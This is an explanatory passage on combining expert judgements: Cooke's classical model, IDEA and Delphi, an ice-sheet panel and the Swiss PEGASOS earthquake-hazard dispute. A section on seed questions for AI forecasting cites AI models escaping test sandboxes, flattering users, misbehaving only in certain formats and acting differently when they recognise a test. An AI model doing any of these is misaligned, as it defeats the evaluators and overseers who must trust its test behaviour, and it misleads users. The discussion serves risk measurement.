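Before combining experts' answers, analysts have to turn each expert's answer into a probability distribution. Most ask for three numbers: the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the usual way to fill in the rest. If an expert estimating a percentage answers 5, 15 and 25, the analysts spread a probability of 45 per cent evenly between 5 and 15, another 45 per cent evenly between 15 and 25, and 5 per cent over each of the remaining ranges, 0 to 5 and 25 to 100. If a quantity has no natural limits, they set them by taking the interval between the lowest and highest percentiles that anyone on the panel gave and extending it by a tenth of its length at each end.

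An expert who thinks an event almost never happens may give zero as the 5th percentile of its rate, which would leave a 5 per cent chance that the rate is negative. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to have such experts think in frequencies, such as the number of cases in a given number of trials. If that fails, analysts usually raise the zero by a tiny amount.

The IDEA protocol instead asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes first keeps the best guess from becoming an anchor, which worried the former NRC adviser whom Coles and colleagues consulted. Analysts then stretch every range to the same level of confidence. If an expert is 60 per cent confident in a range of 10 to 40 with a best guess of 20, a 90 per cent range has to reach one and a half times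 as far on each side of the best guess, from 5 to 50. The stretching is crude, and the term "best guess" is ambiguous. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) point out in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that it could mean the most likely value, the median or the mean.

### Averaging the experts

The simplest way to combine experts is to weight them equally and average the probabilities they give to each possible value. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged percentiles run from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead leaves most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave.

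The two ways of averaging gave different results in an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was quite close to 200.

Equal weighting usually produces a combined distribution that covers the true value about as often as it should, but the distribution tends to be wide because every expert adds some range to it.

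### Letting the experts talk

Experts can also narrow their differences before anyone combines their estimates. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and reduces the influence of famous experts. But because the experts never speak to one another, those who misread the question may keep misreading it.

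The IDEA protocol adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert researches the question and answers privately, the group discusses the anonymous answers, and then everyone answers privately a second time. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and they don't have to agree. Analysts then combine the second answers mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

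The Sheffield method, which Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed at the University of Sheffield, goes further and has the group produce one distribution. The experts first write down their own judgements and then debate them with the help of a facilitator. They must then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole debate, even if their own opinions still differ. This is close to what SSHAC asks of an evaluator.

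Hanea and Nane note that dominant or stubborn members can sway a group's discussion. A group can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, and these three methods, unlike Cooke's, have no built-in way to detect that.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed in the 1980s that analysts should treat each expert as a statistical hypothesis and test it. His method is called the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The experts should give ranges that contain the seed answers as often as they claim, but they aren't expected to know the answers themselves.

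An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should catch the true answer with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analysts count the shares s of the M seed answers that actually fell into each interval, and measure how far s is from p:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, the quantity 2M·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how far counts in four boxes stray by chance. The calibration score is the probability of straying at least as far as the expert did:

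Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2M·I(s, p))

A score near 1 means that the expert's record closely matches what we would expect from a well-calibrated expert, and a score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would almost never have such a record.

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gives safe, enormous ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question,

Inf = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the whole permitted range that the expert's k-th interval takes up. The score is zero if the expert spreads probability evenly over everything, and it grows as the intervals tighten. Analysts average it over the seeds. An expert's weight is proportional to Cal × Inf, provided that Cal is above a cut-off, and is zero otherwise.

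### Two experts on ten seeds

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. Expert A typically gives 30, 50 and 70, and Expert B gives 40, 50 and 60.

| | Ideal | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
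| 2M·I(s, p) | 0 | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | – | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | – | 0.46 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide as Expert A's and have twice the information score, but they fail to contain six answers out of ten. Expert A gets 99.5 per cent of the weight, and a cut-off of 0.01 would remove Expert B altogether.

On a question of interest, Expert A answers 30, 50 and 70, and Expert B answers 75, 80 and 85. Equal weights give about a 50 per cent chance that the true value is above 75, while performance weights with the cut-off give 4 per cent. Without the seed questions, a panel would have no way to choose between these results.

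Information scores affect the weights when calibration scores are of similar size. In a teaching example by TU Delft, one expert scores 0.61 for calibration and 0.56 for information, and another scores 0.33 and 1.35. The second expert gets the larger weight, 57 per cent against 43.

The scores are coarse. With ten seeds nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall below the expert's ranges and half an answer above them. An expert whose ranges caught all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55, so ten seeds barely penalise ranges that are too wide. Hanea and Nane give an example in which two experts' answers are identical except that one has four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts an exact hit as falling below the median. They advise treating any score above about 0.05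 as good and not reading much into differences above that level. They also recommend at least 15 seeds in larger elicitations, where Cooke originally suggested eight to ten.

Most experts fail even this lenient test. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 per cent scored below 0.05.

The cut-off is there partly so that experts can maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not set its level, so analysts often drop the worst-calibrated experts one at a time and keep whichever combination scores best on the seed questions. Excluded experts can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the range over which the distributions extend. In an ice-sheet study published in 2013, completely removing one zero-weight expert cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

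### Do the weights work on other questions?

A combination that analysts have tuned on the seeds should do well on the seeds, so a harder test is whether it does better on questions not used to set the weights. Clemen (2008) raised this question in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. According to Cooke's (2008) reply, Clemen saw no significant advantage over equal weights outside the seeds.

Clemen proposed leaving out one seed at a time and predicting it with weights based on the rest. This test is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a seed that an expert missed badly raises that expert's score, so the weights used to predict each seed favour the experts who got it wrong. Lin and Cheng (2009) also left out one seed at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, and found that both Cooke's weights and equal weights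 significantly outperformed the single best expert.

Cooke and colleagues later used a larger hold-out on 49 studies conducted after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seeds. They set the weights on about 80 per cent of a study's seeds and scored the combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seeds). Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million tries if the two methods were equally good. The product was typically 1.6 times as high. In an earlier round with 33 of these studies, performance weights did better in 26.

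How much better performance weights are depends on what one wants from a forecast. On the held-out seeds, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad, though equal weights were slightly better calibrated. Performance weights scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. But a regulator who fears an underestimated danger more than an over-wide range could choose equal weights based on the same data.

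Single-number predictions also improved, mostly from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. Over 570 predictions, the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.46 times the error from the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times the error from the median of the performance-weighted one. Weighting by performance therefore cut the remaining error by about 12 per cent.

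Cooke and colleagues also tested whether good scores are due to luck. They shuffled each study's answers at random among its experts 1,000 times. If experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed those of 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least across one set of seed questions. They estimate that chance could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

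Newer work weakens the case that the classical model is uniquely good. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts with known answers. The results depended more on the question than on the expert, and combinations based on a different scoring rule were competitive with the classical model. Most of the evidence for performance weights also comes from Cooke's own collection of studies, judged by measures he designed.

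### Why seismic studies usually weight equally

SSHAC wanted organisers to create conditions that justify equal weights. If all the experts have worked from the same data and defended their evaluations, any remaining differences should reflect real ambiguity in the evidence, not unequal competence. At Level 3 there is little need to weight the experts, since a team settles on a single logic tree. Weighting experts by measured skill would also be difficult, because nobody can check an answer about the strongest shaking in 10,000 years, and skill at predicting common earthquakes may not carry over to rare ones.

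The objection is that equal information does not produce equal skill at stating uncertainty. Cooke's experts were also qualified, and three quarters of them failed a basic test of calibration. SSHAC studies normally don't use seed questions, so their organisers cannot tell whether their evaluators would do better. They might, because they prepare through months of workshops and challenge, while many of Cooke's panels had only a day or two, but no one has measured this.

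Seed questions would also help with outliers. When the DOE set aside the ground-motion expert who drove up Livermore's mean, its only evidence was that expert's effect on the result. A score on seed questions, fixed before any hazard calculation, would have given the DOE an independent reason to keep or discount the expert.

### The ice sheets

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked a panel of experts how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. Theory had not settled the question at the time. Models represented some important processes poorly, glaciologists disagreed about whether tall ice cliffs would collapse in a warmer ocean, and satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years.

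In early 2018, 13 experts met in Washington and nine met near London, each group for two days. They gave percentiles for snowfall, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea for each of the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets. They considered two scenarios, in which warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The experts discussed the questions together but answered individually. On the second day they saw the preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did. The analysts left out the answers of two experts who had misunderstood definitions or baseline values.

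The panel also answered 16 seed questions. One seed question from an earlier round of this research asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10. The calibration scores of the remaining 20 experts ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. With the cut-off at 0.01, eight of them received weight, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The top two together received 58 per cent of the weight. Bamber and colleagues did not use the best-scoring cut-off because it would have kept only those two, and they wanted both workshops represented.

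Excluding experts changed the estimate far more than weighting the remaining ones by performance. For 5 °C of warming, the average ice-sheet contribution to sea level by 2100 was 63 cm with the eight remaining experts weighted equally and 59 cm with performance weights. In a simpler calculation that treated the ice sheets as independent, it was 86 cm with all 20 experts weighted equally and 56 cm with only the top two. The low scorers, as a group, expected more sea-level rise, so a planner who suspects that the seed questions tested the wrong skill has reason to consider the higher figure as well.

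The weights were also unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seeds. Eight experts received nonzero weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cross-validation therefore supports the method in general more than any particular set of weights.

Bamber and colleagues' published estimate for 2100 includes the rate of ice loss already under way. At 5 °C of warming, the median is 51 cm and the 90 per cent range is 7 to 178 cm. At 2 °C, the median is 26 cm and the range is 3 to 81 cm. The previous assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for comparable high warming. Part of the long upper tail comes from links between processes. The experts estimated how likely one process was to exceed its 95th percentile if another had, and including these links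 raised the estimates by roughly 15 per cent.

The IPCC used the study in its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021 but kept the panel's figures out of its main projections, which gave a likely rise from all causes of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It put the figures in a separate set of low-confidence projections, alongside a model that includes ice-cliff collapse. Partly on that basis, the IPCC told governments that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

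*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* gives a reason for that caution, arguing that the conditions for trusting calibrated experts are hard to meet for poorly understood phenomena that no one has observed. For example, an expert may predict changes in Iceland's ice caps very well but have no special insight into the collapse of an Antarctic ice cliff.

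### Seed questions about AI systems

AI behaviour offers more seed questions than ice or earthquakes do, because developers and testers produce results every week and publish only some of them, often after a delay. Cooke and colleagues point out that an impractical experiment often suggests a similar one that somebody has already performed without publishing it. Hanea and Nane rank seeds by how close they are to the subject and by whether the answer already exists. Applied to AI, with invented examples, the ranking looks like this:

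| | Answer not yet known to anyone | Answer known but unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: how often will a new model leave its sandbox in next month's test? | Reasonable: how often did it do so in a test that finished last week? |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: how often will it flatter users in next month's test? | Last resort: how often did an older model flatter users? |

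For example, a panel could have estimated the violation rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic published its sandbox results. An expert who gave a range of 20 to 50 per cent, based on Mythos 5's rate of 39 per cent, would have been far from the true figure of 3.1 per cent.

The most useful seed questions would require the same kind of extrapolation as the real question. Analysts could show the experts a model's results in several settings and ask them to predict its result in another that differs in some important way. A model from Dubiński and colleagues that misbehaved mainly when it had to format its answers as code would have made a good seed question. If experts had seen only its results on the standard questions, their predictions for the code format would have shown how wide a range they allow for unfamiliar settings.

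The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent, but ten questions about one model are not. An expert may miss all ten by misjudging that model's disposition, or score very well by happening to judge it correctly. Spreading the questions over many models and developers would reduce the problem. Rates of serious misbehaviour can also range from one in ten to one in a million. When estimates span more than about four powers of ten, Hanea and Nane advise measuring information on a logarithmic scale, because a linear scale hardly distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million.

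The answers to seed questions are also hard to keep from the experts, because the people who know most about a model often work for its developer and may have seen the results. A developer that supplies the answers could pick flattering ones. An outside body such as AISI could write seed questions from its own unpublished tests, but experts who had worked on those tests would have to skip the questions based on them.

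Seeds drawn from tests only measure how well experts predict behaviour in tests. If a system acts differently when it recognises a test, an expert could score perfectly on these seeds and still be wrong about real use. A few seeds could come from real use. For example, before Anthropic reported on its search of past transcripts, a panel could have estimated how many more break-ins as serious as the known ones the search would find. It found none. But that figure depends on what the automatic scan could recognise, and transcripts can't provide seeds about a concealed aim that no system has yet acted on.

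## The contested Swiss PEGASOS study

PEGASOS was a Level 4 study of the earthquake hazard at Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites: Beznau, Gösgen, Leibstadt and Mühleberg. It had no seed questions, so nobody could defend the result by citing the experts' scores. Critics disputed the procedure, the models and the result until 2016.

The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI, called HSK at the time of the study) regulates the plants. According to ENSI (2015), a seminar of officials, industry and academics concluded in 1998 that the national hazard study begun in 1975 was out of date. In 1999 the regulator required the operators to produce new estimates with a thorough evaluation of the uncertainties, and asked for the most elaborate form of the SSHAC procedure. The operators hired Nagra, the national cooperative for nuclear waste disposal, to manage the work, which ran from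 2000 to 2004.

Four teams of experts modelled the sources of earthquakes, five individual experts modelled how rock shakes, and four other experts modelled how the soil at each site changes that shaking. The analysts combined every source model with every rock model and every soil model, which made 80 combinations of experts, each with its own branches.

### A higher hazard than before

The final report, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites (PEGASOS Project)* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004), put the shaking expected on rock once in 10,000 years at between 0.23 and 0.27 *g* at the four sites, on the mean curve. These values are ordinary for a fairly quiet region, since comparable figures for much of the eastern United States run from 0.1 to 0.4 *g*. But the operators' own studies from 1984 to 1996 had given much lower values. On the median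 curve, the PEGASOS estimates were 1.7 to 2.7 times the earlier ones.

The hazard curves were also widely spread. At the level of shaking with a mean frequency of once in 10,000 years, the 84th percentile curve gave a yearly frequency 20 times that of the 16th percentile curve. This ratio is typically 5 to 10 in the central and eastern United States, and was 30 in a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed American nuclear waste repository.

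Small earthquakes shake the ground less in Switzerland than elsewhere, and most of the spread came from the question of whether large ones would too. Switzerland could count as a stable continental interior or as part of an active plate boundary, so the experts considered models from Europe, Japan and both sides of the United States. The few Swiss recordings could not settle the choice. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake at St Dié had shaken the ground much harder than models built from weak Swiss shaking predicted, and the experts concluded they had no strong reason to expect weaker shaking in Switzerland.

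The rise over the older studies is easier to explain, because those studies mishandled the scatter, σ, in their ground-motion models. The engineers treated it as doubt about the median instead of including it in the hazard integral. They replaced each hazard curve with three curves. The original got half the weight, and two copies, one with the shaking multiplied by exp(σ) and one with it divided by exp(σ), got a quarter each.

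For the hypothetical site with a magnitude 6 earthquake every 100 years, median shaking of 0.10 *g* and a σ of 0.6, the older method wrongly gives three curves that end at 0.055, 0.10 and 0.18 *g*. None reaches 0.2 *g*, although shaking reaches that level once in 810 years by the correct calculation.

The engineers also made an arithmetic error. They estimated the total scatter at 0.7 and the part due to uncertainty about the median at 0.2. To remove that part, they subtracted 0.2 from 0.7 and got about 0.5. But the squares of independent spreads add, so the remainder should have been √(0.7² − 0.2²) = 0.67.

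Abrahamson and colleagues reran the 1984 study of Beznau to see how much this mattered. With σ set to zero, they reproduced the old median curve to within 10 per cent. With σ at 0.67 and everything else unchanged, the median was close to the PEGASOS curve. At Leibstadt, the corrected version of the old study was significantly higher than PEGASOS. So the median rose mainly because an old mistake was corrected, and it would have risen without any panel of experts.

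### Klügel's case against the study

J.-U. Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, criticised the study in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (Klügel, 2005), published in *Engineering Geology*. He argued that logic trees and the SSHAC procedure together allow an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties", which could lead to large overestimates of the hazard in seismically quiet regions. He also reported that the preliminary PEGASOS results failed all of the paper's benchmark tests. His lecture from February of that year, *Consistent Reliability between Siting and Design* (Klügel, 2005), sets out the tests and puts the overestimate at a factor of two to three. Klügel blamed the framework rather than the 21 experts, whom the organisers had picked from 101 candidates.

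Before PEGASOS, earthquakes accounted for about 75 per cent of Gösgen's total estimated risk. Klügel found this share strange for a modern plant in a seismically quiet region. The utilities had hoped the new study would improve their knowledge of the earthquake risk.

The argument about accumulation has some mathematics behind it. If n independent questions each spread the logarithm of the shaking by s₁, s₂ and so on, the total spread is

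s = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Four questions with a spread of 0.3 each give a combined spread of 0.6, and nine give 0.9. Klügel concluded that the result becomes more diffuse the harder the experts look for uncertainties, and that SSHAC sets no limit on the number of branches.

The formula supports a narrower conclusion. If experts divide one uncertainty of 0.3 into several smaller ones that add up to 0.3, the total does not change. It grows when they identify a new source of uncertainty, which justifies the increase, or when they count the same one twice. PEGASOS itself contains a counterexample to the general claim. At Beznau and Leibstadt, adding the full set of soil models made the hazard range narrower than on rock, because soft ground amplifies strong shaking less than weak shaking.

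Klügel was right, however, that the procedure had not prevented double counting. The regulator's review team concluded in 2004 that the PEGASOS results might be somewhat too diffuse, mainly because the project had questioned its rock experts and its soil experts separately.

Klügel also denied that σ measures chance at all, attributing it mainly to differences in the regions and conditions in which the recordings were made. Some of σ does come from differences between sites, but removing that part lowers it only from 0.67 to 0.6 at the hypothetical site.

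### Tests or other calculations?

Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) replied in the same journal with *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*. The ten authors included three who had worked on writing the PEGASOS report and four of the study's five ground-motion experts. They complained that Klügel's critique had appeared before the public could read the report. Their main point was that his validation exercises did not validate anything, because they were "merely independent sets of hazard calculations" based on often questionable assumptions, and their various results had no particular significance.

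Klügel's test of the PEGASOS study uses Californian data. The tester builds a simple hazard model for the Swiss site but gives it the earthquake rates of the San Andreas Fault and southern California. The study fails if its estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years is higher than this model's, since Switzerland cannot be more dangerous than California. However, the tester also has to choose a ground-motion formula. Klügel recommends a European one from 1991, but the PEGASOS experts were unsure which formula to use. A failure therefore does not show whether the study overestimates the shaking or the formula underestimates it.

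Another of the tests does use observations. Klügel takes the shaking that the study expects once in 1,000 years and converts it to intensity, a scale based on observed damage, with the formula

log a = 0.25 + 0.25 I

where a is the peak acceleration in cm/s² and I is the intensity. An acceleration of 100 cm/s² corresponds to an intensity of 7. If the site has never experienced the resulting intensity, the study fails.

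Klügel puts the chance that the historical record contains such an event at 89 per cent. For a random process, the chance of at least one once-in-1,000-years event in T years is 1 − exp(−T/1,000), so 89 per cent corresponds to a complete record of about 2,200 years. Swiss earthquake records go back about that far, but they are unlikely to be complete for one riverside site over that whole period. If the useful record covers 700 years, the chance is 50 per cent, and a sound study would fail this test half the time.

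Musson and colleagues therefore overstate their case if they mean that none of the exercises was a test. A comparison with the historical record is a weak test. Failing it should somewhat lower the credence given to the high-hazard branches, but it cannot show that the whole study is wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Other voices in the journal

Three of the seven members of the committee that wrote the procedure joined the discussion. Budnitz, Cornell and Morris (2005) published a three-page comment in the same issue, *Comment on J.U. Klügel's "Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method"*.

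Zhenming Wang of the Kentucky Geological Survey took the criticism further in a comment of the same title (Wang 2005). Wang thought the fault lay in probabilistic hazard analysis itself, which SSHAC had left alone because it dealt only with procedure. One complaint is that a hazard curve combines many possible earthquakes, so no single earthquake corresponds to the once-in-10,000-years shaking. This is true, but analysts can work backwards to find which earthquakes contribute most. For very strong shaking at the four Swiss sites, earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 within 20 kilometres contributed most.

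Wang also argued that the return period is misleading. If one large earthquake strikes every 500 years, the shaking with a return period of 2,500 years is the level that each earthquake has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding. Wang concluded that nobody should expect such shaking once in 2,500 years. But five earthquakes strike in that time, so on average one of them does exceed the level. The objection applies only to people who think the shaking is certain to occur within 2,500 years, when the chance is about 63 per cent.

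Wang is more persuasive about choice, because a regulator must still decide which point on a hazard curve is safe enough. That decision is about acceptable risk, and better seismology would not remove it. Wang sided with Klügel against the procedure but undermined one of Klügel's tests by arguing that nobody should compare the results of a hazard study with historical observations.

### The Refinement Project

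The operators kept the method and paid for a second Level 4 study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, to reduce the uncertainty with new data and better models. It ran from 2008 to 2013 under their industry association, swissnuclear. Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, report that it involved 25 key experts from eight European countries and the United States. The main report has more than 3,000 pages and is supported by 435 technical notes, 90 technical reports and the slides of 490 presentations.

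Teams drilled new boreholes and measured the ground at the plants. Researchers developed ground-motion models specific to Switzerland and a new model of σ that left out the differences between sites, so that the rock and soil experts would no longer count them twice. This dealt with the soundest part of the criticism from 2004 and 2005.

The range narrowed considerably. For vibrations faster than five cycles a second, the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile of the shaking fell from nearly six in PEGASOS to about three. These ratios are not comparable with the factor of 20 above, which measures the uncertainty in how often a given level of shaking is exceeded, not in how strong the shaking is at a given frequency of exceedance.

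The uncertainty due to ground motion on rock fell a great deal but remained the largest part of the total. The uncertainty due to soil rose because different ways of measuring the same ground gave inconsistent results. The uncertainty due to earthquake sources also rose slightly.

Renault (2017), in *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results*, compared the two studies at one site and found their medians very consistent. ENSI was more reserved, finding that the medians could be comparable in some cases but that the second study's means were generally lower. If PEGASOS had overestimated the hazard by Klügel's factor of two to three, better data should have lowered the median by roughly that much. The similar medians count against Klügel's figure, but only moderately, because the second study kept the same method and several of the same people.

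### ENSI refuses the results

ENSI reviewed the project from its beginning and gave its verdict in April 2015. It accepted the work on ground motion and soil, and praised the new data and methods. But it found the part on earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable", so it refused to let the operators use the hazard results for anything relevant to safety.

The project's managers had planned only light work on the sources because they did not expect revisions there to matter much. The regulator had given them some reason to examine the sources more closely, since six of the nine points in its 2004 review of PEGASOS concerned the sources or their links to other parts of the study. Then the Swiss Seismological Service produced a new earthquake catalogue, with a new formula for converting magnitudes measured by local instruments into the scale that hazard models use.

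Such a change can have a large effect. With a Gutenberg–Richter slope b of 1, lowering every magnitude in a catalogue by 0.1 reduces the number of earthquakes above any given magnitude by 21 per cent. In the Refinement Project, the new catalogue lowered the hazard. The source teams finished their work in 2011, but it became obvious only at the closing meeting in May 2013 that much of the fall in hazard came from their part of the study. That part had received the least effort, and its experts had no opportunity to reconsider.

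The project's technical leaders rejected this. Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015), in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, list six criticisms the reviewers made of the source models, about the scope of the work, the largest possible magnitudes, the catalogue, the earthquake rates, the depths and the treatment of uncertainty. They call the criticisms unfounded and accuse the reviewers of not knowing the SSHAC procedure well enough to judge it.

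Some of their answers are strong. ENSI's reviewers had wanted the old and new catalogues to be alternative branches of the logic tree. Abrahamson and Coppersmith reply that the new catalogue corrected and replaced the old one, so the difference between them is not a scientific disagreement. They also point out that SSHAC reviewers should judge whether experts have justified their choices, not propose models of their own.

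Abrahamson and Coppersmith show that the source teams discussed the conversion formula from April 2009 and received calculations of its effects until August 2011. This answers the charge that the teams had ignored the problem, but not the charge that nobody reconvened them in 2013. ENSI shares the responsibility because it had approved the project plan several times, most recently in December 2011. It also conceded that the managers had not formally violated the plan by leaving the source work closed.

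ENSI and the project leaders also followed different guidance. ENSI judged the project by the committee's 1997 guidance, under which experts represent the views of the informed technical community. The reviewers therefore expected the four teams' estimates of the largest possible magnitude to overlap, and some did not. The project leaders followed the NRC's 2012 guidance, under which experts represent technically defensible interpretations instead. They answered that the teams had drawn different source zones, so comparing their largest magnitudes meant little. Both readings are reasonable, but the sponsor and the regulator should have agreed on which guidance to follow once the NRC had published the new version.

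### A hybrid higher than both its parents

ENSI still needed a hazard estimate. It combined the Refinement Project's ground-motion and soil models with a source model from the Swiss Seismological Service, which had completed its own national hazard study in 2015. According to ENSI's official summary, *PEGASOS*, this began as a sensitivity analysis. The combined model gave a higher hazard than either the Refinement Project or the Seismological Service's complete model.

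A result outside the range of its two parents looks odd, but it can easily happen because hazard is roughly a product of how often earthquakes strike and how hard they shake the site. With invented numbers:

| Model | Large earthquakes near the site | Chance that one exceeds 0.3 *g* | Exceedances per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement Project | one in 1,000 years | 2% | 20 |
| Seismological Service | one in 500 years | 1% | 20 |
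| Hybrid | one in 500 years | 2% | 40 |

The parents agree on the total because each is lower than the other on one factor. The hybrid takes the higher value of both.

This weakens an argument that Abrahamson and Coppersmith made in October 2015. They said the close agreement between their results and the Seismological Service's new model supported their own, and inferred that the flaws ENSI saw in the source models had little effect on the hazard. But a hybrid can give a higher hazard than both original models only if the Service's sources imply more hazard than the project's and the project's ground-motion models imply more than the Service's. So the totals agreed partly because these two differences offset each other. Renault adds that the Service may have benefited from the project's work, which would make the two models less independent.

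ENSI had criticised the Refinement Project for never checking that its source experts and ground-motion experts used the same definition of magnitude throughout. That check matters even more for the hybrid, because its earthquake rates come from the Service and its ground-motion models from the project. If the two use slightly different magnitude scales, some of the extra hazard could be an artefact of combining them.

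ENSI sent the operators a draft order in December 2015. The operators welcomed the end of a process that had begun in the late 1990s, but objected to the hybrid. ENSI's guideline required a hazard analysis that followed SSHAC Level 4, and they argued that the hybrid did not qualify because of inconsistencies in method and procedure. They recommended using the Refinement Project's results instead, and asked ENSI to suspend the Level 4 requirement if it refused.

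ENSI (2016) rejected both requests in a letter of 25 May. It argued that a regulator must judge a study independently of the people who produced it, and may reach a different conclusion. It quoted the SSHAC documents in support, including the NRC's warning that even a project that follows every step is not guaranteed acceptance. On this view, Level 4 sets a standard for the operators' study and does not limit what the regulator may decide.

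That is a good defence of ENSI's right to refuse, but it does not address the operators' point that the hybrid fell short of Level 4, whereas the Refinement Project, in their view, had followed it consistently. No panel had weighed the hybrid as a whole, and no integrator had taken responsibility for it as SSHAC requires. ENSI could have defended the hybrid more simply, as a cautious estimate for use until someone produced a better one.

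The order took effect in 2016. ENSI gave the operators until the end of 2018 to update the earthquake safety cases it had first demanded after Fukushima, until mid-2019 for their risk analyses, and until September 2020 for a further set of safety calculations. The draft had set a single deadline of February 2018, but ENSI allowed more time because it accepted that the plants would be competing for the same few specialists.

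### What acceptance depended on

Sponsors pay for the higher SSHAC levels partly to gain regulatory assurance, and the Swiss operators paid for the highest level twice. The first study raised the hazard estimate, and its sharpest critic worked for one of the plants. The second lowered the estimate, and the regulator rejected the study. Both objections had technical substance, but each came from a party with reason to dislike the change.

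ENSI said openly that it examined the source models more closely because they accounted for so much of the reduction. A safety regulator has good reason to scrutinise a reduction in estimated hazard more closely than an increase, since a mistaken reduction can leave a plant unprotected. But a sponsor then cannot count on the procedure alone to get a lower-than-expected result accepted.

Data could not settle the dispute either. Renault considers it very difficult, if not impossible, to test such results against observations, because a good study already uses all the relevant data, leaving none for an independent check. Renault proposes a weaker criterion, that a new study is robust if its results fall within the previous study's range. The Refinement Project meets this criterion, but the PEGASOS range was so wide that many wrong results would also meet it.

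Renault also suggests treating any change of more than 20 per cent as significant. A project plan could automatically reopen any part of the study that changes the hazard by more than that amount, however minor the managers expected the effect to be. Under such a rule, the source teams would have met again in 2013, and ENSI would have had to judge their reasons rather than the fact that they had not met.

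## Expert panels for nuclear waste repositories

The Swiss regulator and the plant operators argued over how well the experts had done their work. In the United States, critics of nuclear waste projects also asked whether the government could have measured the answer instead of relying on experts' opinions. For one repository, a federal rule now allows the Department of Energy to rely on expert judgement only for information that it could not reasonably have collected.

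### How engineers predict a leak

An underground repository has to hold its waste for 10,000 years or more, so nobody can test one in full. Engineers instead use performance assessment, which *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes as a probabilistic evaluation of how much radioactive material might reach the environment over that time.

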